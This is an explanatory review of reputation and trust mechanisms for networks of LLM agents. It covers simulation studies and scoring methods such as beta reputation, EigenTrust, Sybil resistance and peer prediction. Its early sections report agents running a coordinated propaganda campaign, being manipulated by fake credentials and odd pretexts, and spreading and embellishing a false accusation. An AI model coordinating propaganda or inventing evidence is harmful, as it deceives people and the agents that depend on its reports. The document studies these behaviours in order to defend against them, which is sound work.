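*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation from the University of Southern California and its partners that is closer to a social network. It put 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B on an imitation of X. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The candidate was fictitious, according to the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

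The researchers ran three versions of the campaign three times each, with 50 rounds per run. In the first version, operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also held a strategy session every five rounds. Ordinary agents re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average in the first version, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. They did not comment more as coordination increased, and the operators' audience did not become more varied.

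More than 80% of sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag after seeing only ten operator posts, while opposed agents took longer. But as Orlando and colleagues acknowledge, using a hashtag does not mean believing in the campaign, and an opponent may use one to argue against it. They also ran no version without a campaign, so their comparisons show what coordination added when ten agents were already pushing the same message.

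The researchers claim that telling operators who their teammates were worked almost as well as letting them plan together. They write that operators received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but in the appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as also containing explicit instructions for coordination. If so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to coordinate with them. Ballon reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and found "consistent results", but gives no figures.

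### False credentials and invented popularity

A seller can also invent a good reputation for itself. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents bought meals and building work for customers. In some runs, a seller's description listed fake credentials, such as a place in the Michelin guide and a nomination for a James Beard award. In others, it claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted a made-up review. The researchers compared how often assistants paid the seller when its description was false and when it was honest.

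Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no change under any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted both the credentials and the invented popularity. GPT-4o paid manipulative sellers more often, and the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were particularly easy to sway with either tactic. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to support firm conclusions.

The stronger models' resistance is encouraging, but no seller in the test had real credentials, so an assistant that ignores all credentials would have done as well as one that can spot false ones. A separate test gives some reason to suspect that the models ignored them. Bansal and colleagues found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. An assistant that barely compares sellers would ignore real awards as well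 as fake ones.

Agents that resist familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller haggled over coffee beans. In 1,000 rounds of ordinary bargaining between agents running on GPT-5.1, every deal left both sides better off. But some sellers accepted a loss when buyers used odd pretexts generated from Wikipedia articles, such as a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly capped the price at $2 a bean. The paper reports similar weaknesses in GPT-5.4. The sellers could only make, accept or refuse offers, so they could not look the treaty up. However, they knew what the beans were worth to them and could have refused a losing deal without checking the claim.

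### How a falsehood spreads, step by step

These results suggest that the purchasing agent, knowing nothing about the accuser, would give the scheduling agent's accusation the same weight as any other post. The experimenters mostly built this equal treatment into their tests. Yu and colleagues gave an agent every neighbour's answer in the same form, and Yan and colleagues gave agents no record for telling a liar from an honest witness. Without such a record, agents cited the false and honest testimony about equally often, but they adopted the false testimony at a rate of 70.7%, against 25.4% for the honest testimony. Some defences for agent teams replace equal weights with scores.

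Other agents then repeat the accusation, and readers take the repetition as confirmation. The experiments support this only indirectly. More attackers caused more errors in the fully connected group, and claims of popularity won sales from weaker models. Operators in the social-network simulation cited their teammates' engagement as a reason to re-share a post, but they also had orders to promote the campaign. None of these tests varied the number of copies of a single report while holding everything else fixed, so the idea that agents mistake copies for independent evidence is still an inference. Harm also doesn't require repetition, since most of the harm in the turnip stories was done before anyone had repeated anything.

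Readers may lose track of who made the accusation as it passes between agents. This seems likely on an ordinary forum, where nobody has to cite a source, but the evidence for it is also indirect. Yan and colleagues required agents to attach a reference to every factual claim, and the lie still spread. By the third round, statements that relied only on the lie were on average 2.7 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.3 steps for those that relied only on the truth. Keeping the source visible is therefore not enough to stop a falsehood. It may still help, since the agents least willing to endorse the lie were the observers, who mostly went back to the original testimony in their second round.

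Finally, agents add supporting details of their own. The best evidence is still the 299-comment thread on Microsoft's forum, which is a single case without a control group. Yan and colleagues forbade honest agents to invent events, and Yu and colleagues did not count what honest agents made up, so neither study measured this. In the turnip stories, an invented event misled groups more than an old report with a false date, so an agent that embellishes an accusation may do more harm than one that only passes it on.

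## How trust scores are computed from experience and ratings

The agents in those experiments lacked a record of past accuracy, which a trust score would have provided. Researchers developed the best-known ways of computing such scores between 2000 and 2006 for online auctions, file-sharing networks and software agents that traded computing services.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, assume that an agent behaves well with some unknown probability *p*, and they estimate *p* from past outcomes. If *r* is the number of good outcomes and *s* the number of bad ones, then

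score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any evidence, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a beta distribution over *p*, proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ, and the score is its mean. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad outcome scores 8/10. A single good outcome gives 2/3, where a plain percentage would give 100%.

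Ratings can be partial, so a half-satisfied client can add 0.5 to *r* and 0.5 to *s*. Ratings from larger transactions can also carry more weight, so that a hundred one-dollar sales count no more than one hundred-dollar sale. This makes "speed washing" with trivial sales less profitable, but accomplices can still report large sales to each other. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings beforehand by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

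If an agent with 98 good outcomes then makes ten false claims in a row, its score is still 99/110, or 0.90. A purchasing agent that relies on any source above 0.8 would keep believing it until the 24th false claim.

### Forgetting old outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to give old outcomes less weight. If an agent has *n* outcomes, outcome *i* has weight λⁿ⁻ⁱ, where λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. All outcomes count equally when λ = 1, and only the latest counts when λ = 0. The system doesn't have to store the whole history, because it can multiply *r* and *s* by λ before adding each new outcome.

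With λ = 0.9, the latest false claim counts for 1, the one before it for 0.9, the one before that for 0.81, and so on. The ten false claims add up to 6.51. The 98 good outcomes are all at least ten steps old, so together they count for only 3.49. The score is therefore (3.49 + 1) / (3.49 + 6.51 + 2), or about 0.37. It had already dropped below 0.8 at the second false claim.

| History | Score without forgetting | Score with λ = 0.9 |
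|---|---|---|
| 10 good outcomes | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 98 good | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 98 good, then 1 bad | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 98 good, then 10 bad | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 98 good, then 10 bad, then 20 good | 0.92 | 0.85 |

This faster reaction also puts honest agents at a disadvantage. With λ = 0.9, an agent's total for good outcomes never exceeds 10, however many it has, so no agent can score above 11/12, or about 0.92. If a community required 0.95 for sensitive work, no agent would qualify. The ceiling also removes most of the difference between a veteran and a newcomer with ten good outcomes. A veteran that makes one honest mistake loses about 0.08 instead of 0.01.

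Forgetting also helps a liar that behaves well for a while. In the table, twenty good outcomes bring the liar back to 0.85. Because the formula counts outcomes, not days, a fast agent might do this within an hour. Giving small transactions little weight doesn't fully solve the problem, since even a worthless transaction makes every earlier outcome one step older. Twenty nearly worthless sales would raise the liar from 0.37 to about 0.44, close to a stranger's 0.5.

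With a milder factor of λ = 0.99, the ceiling is 0.99, but the ten false claims lower the score only to 0.85. Jøsang and Ismail suggest choosing λ according to how quickly the agent's behaviour is likely to change, which is hard to judge when the agent's provider may update its language model at any time. Forgetting relaxes the plain formula's assumption that behaviour never changes, but the score still falls only after a changed agent has produced some bad outcomes.

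### When to ask witnesses

A stranger and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes can both have a score of 0.5. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) uses the beta formula for an agent's own experience and adds a measure of confidence to tell such cases apart. Confidence is the probability that the other agent's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, it is 20% for the stranger and about 96% for the agent with 100 outcomes.

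An agent using TRAVOS asks others for their opinions only when its confidence is below a set minimum. If it already has plenty of experience, more opinions would improve accuracy only slightly, and misleading ones could do more harm than good. When it asks, each witness reports how many good and bad outcomes it has had, and the agent adds these to its own counts. Hu and colleagues point out that TRAVOS gives old and recent dealings equal weight, so it reacts slowly to a change in behaviour.

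Adding up witnesses' counts works as well as first-hand experience if the witnesses tell the truth and judge success in the same way, and if the agent being rated treats everyone alike. Teacy and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold widely. A competitor has a reason to understate another agent's reliability, and a partner has a reason to overstate it. An agent may also serve its most valued clients better than the rest. By the same logic, an invoicing agent that steals only from its largest clients would receive honest, positive ratings from the small ones.

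The sum is also wrong if it counts the same dealing twice. The gossip rule in Yu and Singh's *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities* (2000) has this problem. Ratings lie between −1 and 1. An agent ignores gossip from a sender it distrusts. Otherwise, it multiplies its trust in the sender by the sender's rating of the target and uses the result to adjust its own rating of the target.

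Suppose the purchasing agent trusts the scheduling agent at 0.6 and has no view of the invoicing agent. If the scheduling agent reports that it rates the invoicing agent at −0.8, the purchasing agent's own rating of the invoicing agent falls from 0 to −0.48. If a second sender, also trusted at 0.6, passes on the same rating, it falls to −0.73, and a third such report lowers it to −0.86. The gossip rule does not test whether the senders share a source, although the same paper counts each witness only once when an agent has asked for testimony.

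*An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) describes a later design in which agents pass on only the beliefs they formed from their own dealings. This would stop honest agents from recirculating a rumour, but a liar could still claim first-hand experience, and an agent could still invent some, as several did in the thread on Microsoft's forum.

### Discounting a witness

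The usual answer to unreliable witnesses is to count their reports for less. Jøsang and Ismail start by converting a record of *r* good and *s* bad outcomes into three parts that sum to one:

- belief, *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief, *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty, 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The system multiplies the belief and disbelief in a witness's report by the system's own belief in the witness. Whatever this removes becomes uncertainty.

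Suppose the invoicing agent's score starts at 0.5 and a witness reports eight bad outcomes with it and no good ones. If the witness has a record of eight good outcomes and no bad ones, belief in it is 0.8, its report counts as 3.6 bad outcomes, and the score falls to 0.18. If the witness's record is eight good and eight bad, the report counts as only 1.1 bad outcomes and the score falls to 0.32. If the witness has no record, the report counts for nothing and the score stays at 0.5. A proven liar's accusation also leaves the score at 0.5 rather than raising it, which is sensible because liars sometimes accuse guilty agents.

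A system still needs a way to find out which witnesses are reliable. Many methods assume that unfair witnesses are a minority and discount any witness who disagrees with the majority. On Microsoft's forum, such a method would probably have discounted the agent that called the accusation a witch hunt and trusted the agents that had joined in the accusation.

Teacy and colleagues avoid this by judging a witness on the accuracy of its past opinions, whether or not others agreed. They adjust or ignore opinions from witnesses with a poor record. If the scheduling agent had praised five suppliers that the purchasing agent found unreliable, the scheduling agent's sixth recommendation would carry little weight, even if the whole forum repeated it.

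This method should catch false praise more easily than false accusations. An agent that believes false praise goes ahead with the deal and learns that the praise was false. An agent that believes a false accusation avoids the accused agent, so it never gains the experience that would expose the accuser. It could reduce this problem by occasionally giving small, low-risk jobs to agents with bad reputations, though these jobs would not reveal a thief that waits for valuable data.

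### References that an agent carries with it

An agent that has just joined a community may have no experience of its own and not know whom to ask. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents a model called FIRE, which handles this case with "certified reputation". The agent being assessed collects ratings from its former partners and presents them itself, as a job applicant provides references.

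These references rate how well the agent performed on some aspect of its service, rather than endorsing it in general. They also save the newcomer a search for witnesses, which can take too long or find nobody. In simulations where agents chose among service providers of varying quality, Huynh and colleagues found that certified reputation made the model significantly more robust. Certified reputation could also help the smeared invoicing agent, which could show its references directly to the purchasing agent without first persuading the forum's members.

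This method is weaker because the agent may choose which references to show. Suppose it has satisfied 70 of its 100 clients. Under the beta formula, its full record gives a score of about 0.70. If it shows references only from ten satisfied clients, a reader who treats them as the whole record would calculate a score of 0.92. References are therefore better evidence that an agent can do a job than that it usually does.

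Huynh and colleagues list robustness against lying as one requirement for a trust model. They address it partly by drawing on several kinds of source, so that each can be compared with the others. This protects an agent only to the extent that the sources are independent, because a group of colluding agents could both give false witness reports and sign false references.

### EigenTrust and the weight of every witness

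Weighting a witness by its reputation leads to a regress, because that reputation depends on other witnesses, whose reputations depend on still others. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) deals with this by computing everyone's trust at once. EigenTrust was designed to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, where users download directly from each other's computers.

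Each agent *i* first works out *d*ᵢⱼ, the number of satisfactory dealings it has had with agent *j* minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. It then converts these differences into shares:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*d*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*d*ᵢₖ, 0)

Here max(*d*ᵢⱼ, 0) replaces a negative difference with zero, and the sum runs over all agents *k*. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is agent *i*'s normalised local trust in agent *j*. If agent B has a balance of nine with A and one with X, it gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to X. Each agent's trust values add up to one, so a liar can't inflate an accomplice's score by claiming a million satisfactory dealings.

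Because of this step, a terrible experience counts the same as never having met, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. An accuser can withdraw its own trust from the invoicing agent, but it can't subtract any of the trust that others have given. This limits the effect of any accusation, whether true or false.

The algorithm then repeats one calculation until the numbers stop changing, replacing *t* each time with the value on the right:

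*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*

The list *t* contains all agents' trust values, which add up to 1. *C* is the table of local trust, with *c*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*, and *C*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying *C*ᵀ by *t* gives each agent the trust that others place in it, weighted by how much the community trusts those others. The list *p* divides one unit of trust equally among the pre-trusted agents, which the system's designer chose to trust from the start, and gives everyone else zero. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result comes from *p*. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

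The process resembles a visitor moving between agents. The visitor usually moves to an agent that the current agent trusts, chosen in proportion to local trust. With probability *a*, it moves to a randomly chosen pre-trusted agent instead. An agent's trust value is the share of time the visitor spends with it.

### Four agents and a closed pair

Suppose a community has four agents, A, B, X and Y. A trusts only B. B gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to X, perhaps because X once did a small job well. X and Y trust only each other.

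With *a* = 0, one small favourable rating from B is enough to move trust to X in every round, and none of it returns because X and Y pass no trust outside their pair. If all four agents start with a quarter of the trust each, A and B together hold about 10% after 30 rounds, and X and Y eventually hold everything.

If *a* = 0.2 and A and B are the pre-trusted agents, one-fifth of all trust returns to A and B in each round. The values settle at about 0.41 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.09 for X and 0.08 for Y. X and Y together still hold about 17% of the trust because they keep passing it back and forth, which is a large share given that their only outside support is a tenth of B's trust.

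| Value of *a*, with A and B pre-trusted | Trust held by X and Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5% |

Raising *a* weakens the pair, but it also makes the scores depend less on the community's experience and more on the designer's choice of pre-trusted agents. If the designer mistakenly pre-trusts X along with A and B, the pair's share at *a* = 0.2 rises from 17% to 45%. Kamvar and colleagues recommend pre-trusting very few participants, such as the network's designers, and treat how to choose them as an open problem. In a community of competing principals, whoever chooses the pre-trusted agents has considerable power over everyone else's standing.

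Kamvar and colleagues simulated EigenTrust in networks where up to 70% of participants were malicious. When the malicious participants acted independently and always offered fake files, fakes made up around 10% of downloads, mostly because of honest users' mistakes. However, the simulation assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In the full design, participants compute one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, and a coordinated group of more than 40% of participants could influence the result. Such a group is easy to assemble with fake identities, and theorists have since proved limits on how well any score can resist them.

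Trust scores can also concentrate attention when nobody is attacking the system. In another simulation, with 20 honest participants, users always downloaded from the most trusted participant offering the file. One participant drew more and more of the downloads, which raised its trust further. A different participant became dominant in each run. The researchers fixed this by choosing sources at random in proportion to trust and reserving a 10% chance for sources with no trust, so that newcomers could earn some. A forum that always lists its highest-rated agents first could produce the same effect.

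Finding closed groups directly is hard because honest partners also rate each other highly. Marcianò illustrates this with twelve agents in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*. A search for pairs with high and similar mutual ratings flags two pairs of colluders, but also three honest agents. A further test clears those three by checking for trust from the other agents, which only the colluders lack. Marcianò also objects that EigenTrust flattens the scores of honest agents while it suppresses dishonest ones. The twelve-agent example is small and its ratings are very clear-cut, so it doesn't establish how well the test would work against colluders who also gain the trust of some honest agents.

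### Reliable workers and reliable witnesses

All these methods give each agent a single score unless their users keep separate records. Huynh and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two news providers. One is always accurate but sometimes slow, and the other always has the latest news but can't guarantee that it is right. A single score can't help a client choose between them, because the choice depends on what the client needs.

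A single score also mixes competence with honesty. An agent that makes random errors in one case out of ten has about the same score as a perfectly competent agent that lies in one case out of ten. But the liar can choose when to lie, so a client with a lot at stake should expect worse results than the score implies. A single score also combines performance across subjects, although an agent that knows tax law may know nothing about software security. Researchers have since tested separate scores for each skill on agents that run on language models.

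Combining job performance and the accuracy of accusations in one score does the most harm when an agent that is good at its job makes an accusation. Suppose a scheduling agent has arranged 90 meetings without a mistake and made ten accusations, two of which turned out to be true. Its combined record of 92 good outcomes and eight bad ones gives a score of 0.91. Scored separately, it gets 0.99 for scheduling and 0.25 for accusations. A purchasing agent deciding whether to believe its next accusation needs the 0.25, but a platform with one score per agent would show 0.91.

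Jøsang and Ismail's system is prone to this error. The discounting method they adopted weights a report by the listener's opinion of the witness's advice. In their own version, a central service instead weights it by the witness's general reputation, earned through transactions. Kamvar and colleagues explicitly argue that participants who are honest about the files they provide are also likely to be honest when they rate others.

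This is a reasonable guess about people who have no reason to lie, but it is much weaker against an attacker that knows the scoring rule. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack in which one malicious group offers only genuine files, earns a good reputation, and uses it to vouch for another group that offers only fakes. The system judges members only by the files they offer, so it rates everyone in the first group highly. The smear on Microsoft's forum also relied on the standing of an established agent, although that agent was manipulated and was not an accomplice.

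Some designs keep an agent's record as a partner separate from its record as a source of information about others. In Yu and Singh's 2002 model, agents record another agent's "expertise", its ability to act in a trustworthy manner, separately from its "sociability", its ability to refer them to other trustworthy agents. In TRAVOS, agents judge witnesses by their past reports. On a platform that took either approach, an agent's 90 well-arranged meetings would not give its accusations more weight.

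The separate record for accusations will usually be short, because most agents complete many tasks but rarely accuse others, and an accusation can be recorded as right or wrong only after someone has found out the truth. If three of the scheduling agent's accusations have been checked and two were correct, its score as an accuser is 0.60. By TRAVOS's measure, with a margin of 0.1, the purchasing agent could have only about 34% confidence in that score.

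## What theory proves about fake identities and dishonest ratings

The formulas for trust scores mostly assume that each name belongs to a different party and that raters don't try to deceive. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) consider three ways a participant can exploit these assumptions: abandoning a bad name and returning under a new one (whitewashing), rating others dishonestly, and inventing extra identities to praise itself. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about all three.

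### Why one party can pose as many

A purchasing agent that meets another agent online receives only messages and can't see who or what sent them. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) found that, without a trusted authority, the only direct way for it to test whether two names belong to two parties is to demand something that one party could not do alone.

Suppose the purchasing agent gives every name a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a full minute to solve, and requires all the names to solve their puzzles during the same minute. This limits an attacker with one ordinary machine to one name, but an attacker with fifty times the computing power can still support fifty. Harder puzzles don't help, because they exclude the honest participants with the least computing power before they stop the attacker.

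Timing matters even more, because if names are tested at different times, one ordinary machine can pass the test repeatedly and support an unlimited number of names. Tests at different times are normal on a forum that agents join whenever they like. Douceur describes a partial remedy, in which the holder of each name has to keep storing a large, unique file and produce random excerpts on demand. This can expose an attacker later, but it takes up most of an honest participant's storage.

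Letting members vouch for newcomers creates another weakness. If a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for it, an attacker with five accepted names can add as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can get several names accepted if members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, it can present a different name to each group of five, and each group will vouch for the name it tested, which gives the attacker 20 names.

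Douceur's model unrealistically favors the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can overload the network, and this makes his negative result stronger. He concludes that tests could work only if all parties had nearly equal resources and everyone tested every name at the same time. He considers both conditions unrealistic in a large system.

The result doesn't rule out using a central authority, which may have been set up for another purpose. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that derived each member's identity partly from its internet address, and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have weakened the network's defences even if the network itself stayed the same.

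The result also doesn't imply that extra identities always do harm. Fifty accounts held by one person are dangerous on a forum that gives each account a vote, but much less so where votes have no effect. Agents add a difficulty because one principal may have good reasons to run fifty of them. Even if a perfect test showed that the fifty agents run on separate machines, they could still serve the same interests.

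### Why newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled a community that pairs its members at random in each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name. After each round, some members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

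When names are permanent, members can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who cheated without cause in the previous round. When members can change names freely, a cheat can take a new name after every round and earn 2 each time, instead of the 1 it would earn by cooperating. The community can prevent this by having established members cheat each newcomer, who must cooperate anyway for one round before the others treat it as one of them. A cheat that changes its name gains 1 from cheating but usually loses 1 in the next round, when it would otherwise have earned 1. The new name therefore leaves it about 2 worse off in that round, so cheating isn't worthwhile unless it expects to leave soon.

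Honest newcomers lose out under this arrangement. An established member and a newcomer together earn 1 instead of 2. If newcomers cooperate with each other and members stay for an average of 20 rounds, the community loses about 5% of what it could have earned. If members stay for an average of only four rounds, it loses about 19%. A forum where agents come and go quickly would therefore lose a larger share.

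Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable convention can produce substantially more cooperation than this when the community is large, members can change names freely, and a small share of members are malicious or make mistakes. A convention is stable if no member can do better by departing from it. The main reason for the limit is that the community can't tell a newcomer from a returning cheat, so it has to treat them the same. If it treated newcomers almost as well as established members, members would gain by cheating and starting again under a new name.

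One convention avoids this only if nobody ever cheats. Under it, members mistreat newcomers only if an established member cheated in the previous round. In a community of 10,000 members who each make a mistake once in a thousand rounds, somebody makes one in almost every round, so newcomers suffer almost constantly.

Hu and colleagues take the result as proof that reputation works only if creating an identity requires some sacrifice. That is true if dues count as a sacrifice, but Friedman and Resnick also show that much cooperation survives when registration is free. Their model assumes that each player uses one name at a time, a limitation that matters more for agents. On an agent forum, an attacker could register 1,000 accounts, put them all through the waiting period at once, and keep them until needed. Dues deter this only if the attacker has to give up something of value for each account.

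Friedman and Resnick also suggest giving each person a single certificate for a community, unconnected to the person's real identity and impossible to replace. Newcomers could then be trusted immediately, because anyone who abused that trust would keep the bad record. If several forums counted as one community, someone expelled from one could be kept out of the others. Somebody would still have to check that nobody received two certificates. In an agent community, the certificate would presumably belong to the agent's principal.

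### Why a score that ignores names can't be safe

Many scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so if two participants swapped names and all their ratings, they would swap scores too. Theorists call such scores symmetric, and Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes them as unchanged by relabelling. eBay's early totals were symmetric, and so is a beta score that counts everyone's ratings equally.

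Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that ignores participants' names, is Sybil-proof unless it rates everybody the same. A score is Sybil-proof if a participant can't get ahead by creating identities. To see why symmetric scores fail, suppose that a forum has 100 agents and the one with the worst score creates 100 accounts. It has these accounts rate each other exactly as the original 100 agents rated each other. The forum now consists of two identical halves, so each copy must get the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an account that ties with the best-rated agent on the forum.

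This argument assumes that accounts are free and that the attacker can make up any ratings between them. A real platform might notice 100 accounts that nobody outside the group has ever rated. It could also consider when each account joined or whether it has paid a fee, but then its protection depends on how hard those things are to fake.

Treating some participants differently is necessary to stop agents from gaining by inventing fake identities, but it isn't enough. EigenTrust is not symmetric if it has pre-trusted agents, yet in the earlier four-agent example with *a* = 0.2, inventing Y raises agent X's score from about 0.04 to 0.09.

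### Trust from one agent's point of view

Cheng and Friedman's positive results concern scores each evaluator calculates from its own position in the network. One such method treats trust like water flowing through pipes. Each agent sets a capacity on its link to every agent it trusts. A target's score is the largest amount that can flow from the evaluator to the target at once without exceeding any link's capacity.

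Suppose the purchasing agent trusts agent A up to 5 units and agent B up to 4. A trusts an attacker, X, up to 2 units, and B trusts X up to 1. No other honest agent trusts X, so at most 3 units can reach it, and its score is 3. If X creates ten identities and gives each of them 1,000 units of trust, whatever reaches them still has to pass through the links from A and B. None of the ten can score above 3, and neither could any of 1,000 identities. X can raise this limit only by winning more trust from honest agents.

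The bottleneck also limits slander. X can cut off only the flow that passes through it, so withdrawing its trust can't lower an innocent agent's score by more than 3 units. The protection is weaker if an attacker manipulates honest agents, as one did on Microsoft's forum. The calculation must then count those agents on the attacker's side, and the bottleneck becomes all the trust that other members have placed in them.

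The limit of 3 applies to each identity separately, because the system calculates each score without regard to the others and so counts the same 3 units of trust again for every identity. If the purchasing agent will pay $1 in advance per unit of score, 1,000 of X's identities could take $3,000 from it. On a forum that added up votes weighted by score, the same 1,000 identities would have a combined weight of up to 3,000.

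Whether theorists call a system Sybil-proof also depends on how they define an attacker's profit. In *On the sybil-proofness of accounting mechanisms*, Seuken and Parkes (2011) showed that systems meeting three requirements cannot prevent an especially profitable kind of Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result no longer holds under stricter definitions of profit.

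### How AgentValve limits the total

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that makes all of an attacker's identities share one limit. The system measures trust as an amount of money. To pay a seller $3, a buyer needs one or more routes to the seller through the trust network, with a combined $3 of unused capacity. A program on a blockchain checks the routes, makes the payment, and reserves the capacity on every link along them until the buyer reports how the deal went.

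In the example above, paying $3 to one of X's identities would fill both links that lead to X. Until the purchasing agent reported on that deal, neither it nor any other buyer whose routes used those links could pay another of X's identities. Zhang and colleagues prove that the amount honest agents stand to lose at any moment never exceeds the total capacity of their links to the attacker's agents.

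The next step depends on the buyer's report. A good report frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. A neutral report, or no report by the deadline, only frees the capacity. A bad report permanently destroys the capacity, so a fraud that the buyer notices and reports uses up the trust that made it possible.

A new seller can get its first link from one of several trusted agents that the designers choose at the start. The seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives capacity equal to the fee. Splitting $100 among 1,000 new identities still buys $100 of capacity in total.

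Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the exposure stayed within the limit. Under two simpler policies, which scaled payments to the total number or value of positive ratings, 10,000 identities could attract 10,000 times as much money as one. The researchers had set up those policies to make exposure grow in proportion to the number of identities. The test therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but provides little evidence of how the system would compare with a better rival.

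Tests of ordinary payments reveal more about the drawbacks of this protection. In a trust network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 attempted payments failed because no set of routes had enough capacity. Even the most generous limits on route length and number let only 50 through. In a denser artificial network with 8,192 participants, similar limits let all the payments through. A young community would thus have to refuse many honest deals. Processing a simple payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

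As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee covers what honest agents could lose at one moment, but not what they lose over time. If X does ten honest $3 jobs, the good reports add $30 of capacity, and X could then disappear with $33. Fraud that clients don't notice is worse, because each time it brings the seller good reports and more capacity. If a cheated client doesn't report before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud.

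False complaints could also do damage, because a bad report destroys capacity on links between honest agents. An attacker has to pay honest sellers before it can make such complaints. If routes can have up to six links, each dollar it has paid can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents. False complaints had no such price in Microsoft's forum. The attacker's true price may be lower than what it paid, however, because it might get a refund or something useful for its money. An attacker can also block honest buyers by repeatedly reserving capacity and withholding its report until the deadline.

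### Paying raters to be honest

Limits on fake identities do not make real clients rate honestly. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, a method that pays for honest ratings even when nobody can check them. It rewards a client according to how well its rating predicts another client's rating.

Paying clients for ratings that agree can fail to produce honest ratings. Suppose five in six invoicing agents are careful and have a 90% chance of satisfying each client, while the sixth is careless and has only a 50% chance. A client that has had a bad experience should put the chance that its agent is careful at 50%, and the chance that another client would be satisfied at 70%. If the platform paid for agreement, this client would expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

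Peer prediction corrects for this by treating each client's rating as a forecast of another client's report and paying for the forecast's accuracy, not for agreement. The platform calculates that a good rating implies an 86% chance that the other client is satisfied, and a bad one implies a 70% chance. One suitable payment is $10 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²), where *q* is the forecast probability of the other client's actual report.

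| Client's own rating | Other client reports good | Other client reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $9.80 | $2.60 |
| Bad | $9.10 | $5.10 |

If the other client is honest, a dissatisfied client can expect $7.90 for telling the truth and $7.64 for lying, while a satisfied client can expect $8.80 for telling the truth and $8.54 for lying. Each client therefore does best by being honest, as long as the others are honest.

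The advantage is only 26 cents, so a 50-cent bribe would outweigh it. The platform could multiply all the payments by ten, but then a single rating might cost it $98.

A more serious problem is that honesty is not the only stable outcome. If every client always reports a good experience, each receives $9.80, and a client that deviates gets only $9.10. If every client always reports a bad one, each receives $5.10, and a client that deviates gets only $2.60. In both cases the ratings contain no information. Always reporting a good experience also pays better than honesty, which earns an average of about $8.65. Clients that can coordinate therefore have a reason to do it, and agents running on the same model might end up doing it without coordinating.

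Peer prediction also assumes that the two clients are different parties. An attacker that controls both accounts can collect payments for agreeing with itself, which brings back Douceur's problem. The platform and its clients also need to know, at least roughly, how common careless agents are and how often they fail.

### Limiting the damage a rater can do

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The Influence Limiter*, let raters report whatever they like but limit how far each one can move the system's predictions. They designed the method for recommender systems, but a simplified version could apply to a forum that displays the probability that a claim is true.

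Suppose the forum shows 50% for a claim and a new rater, whose influence is 0.02, calls the claim true. The forum moves its estimate 2% of the way towards certainty, from 50% to 51%. Once someone has established the truth, the forum updates the rater's influence, *R*:

new *R* = *R* + *w* × (error before the rating − error of the rater's own prediction)

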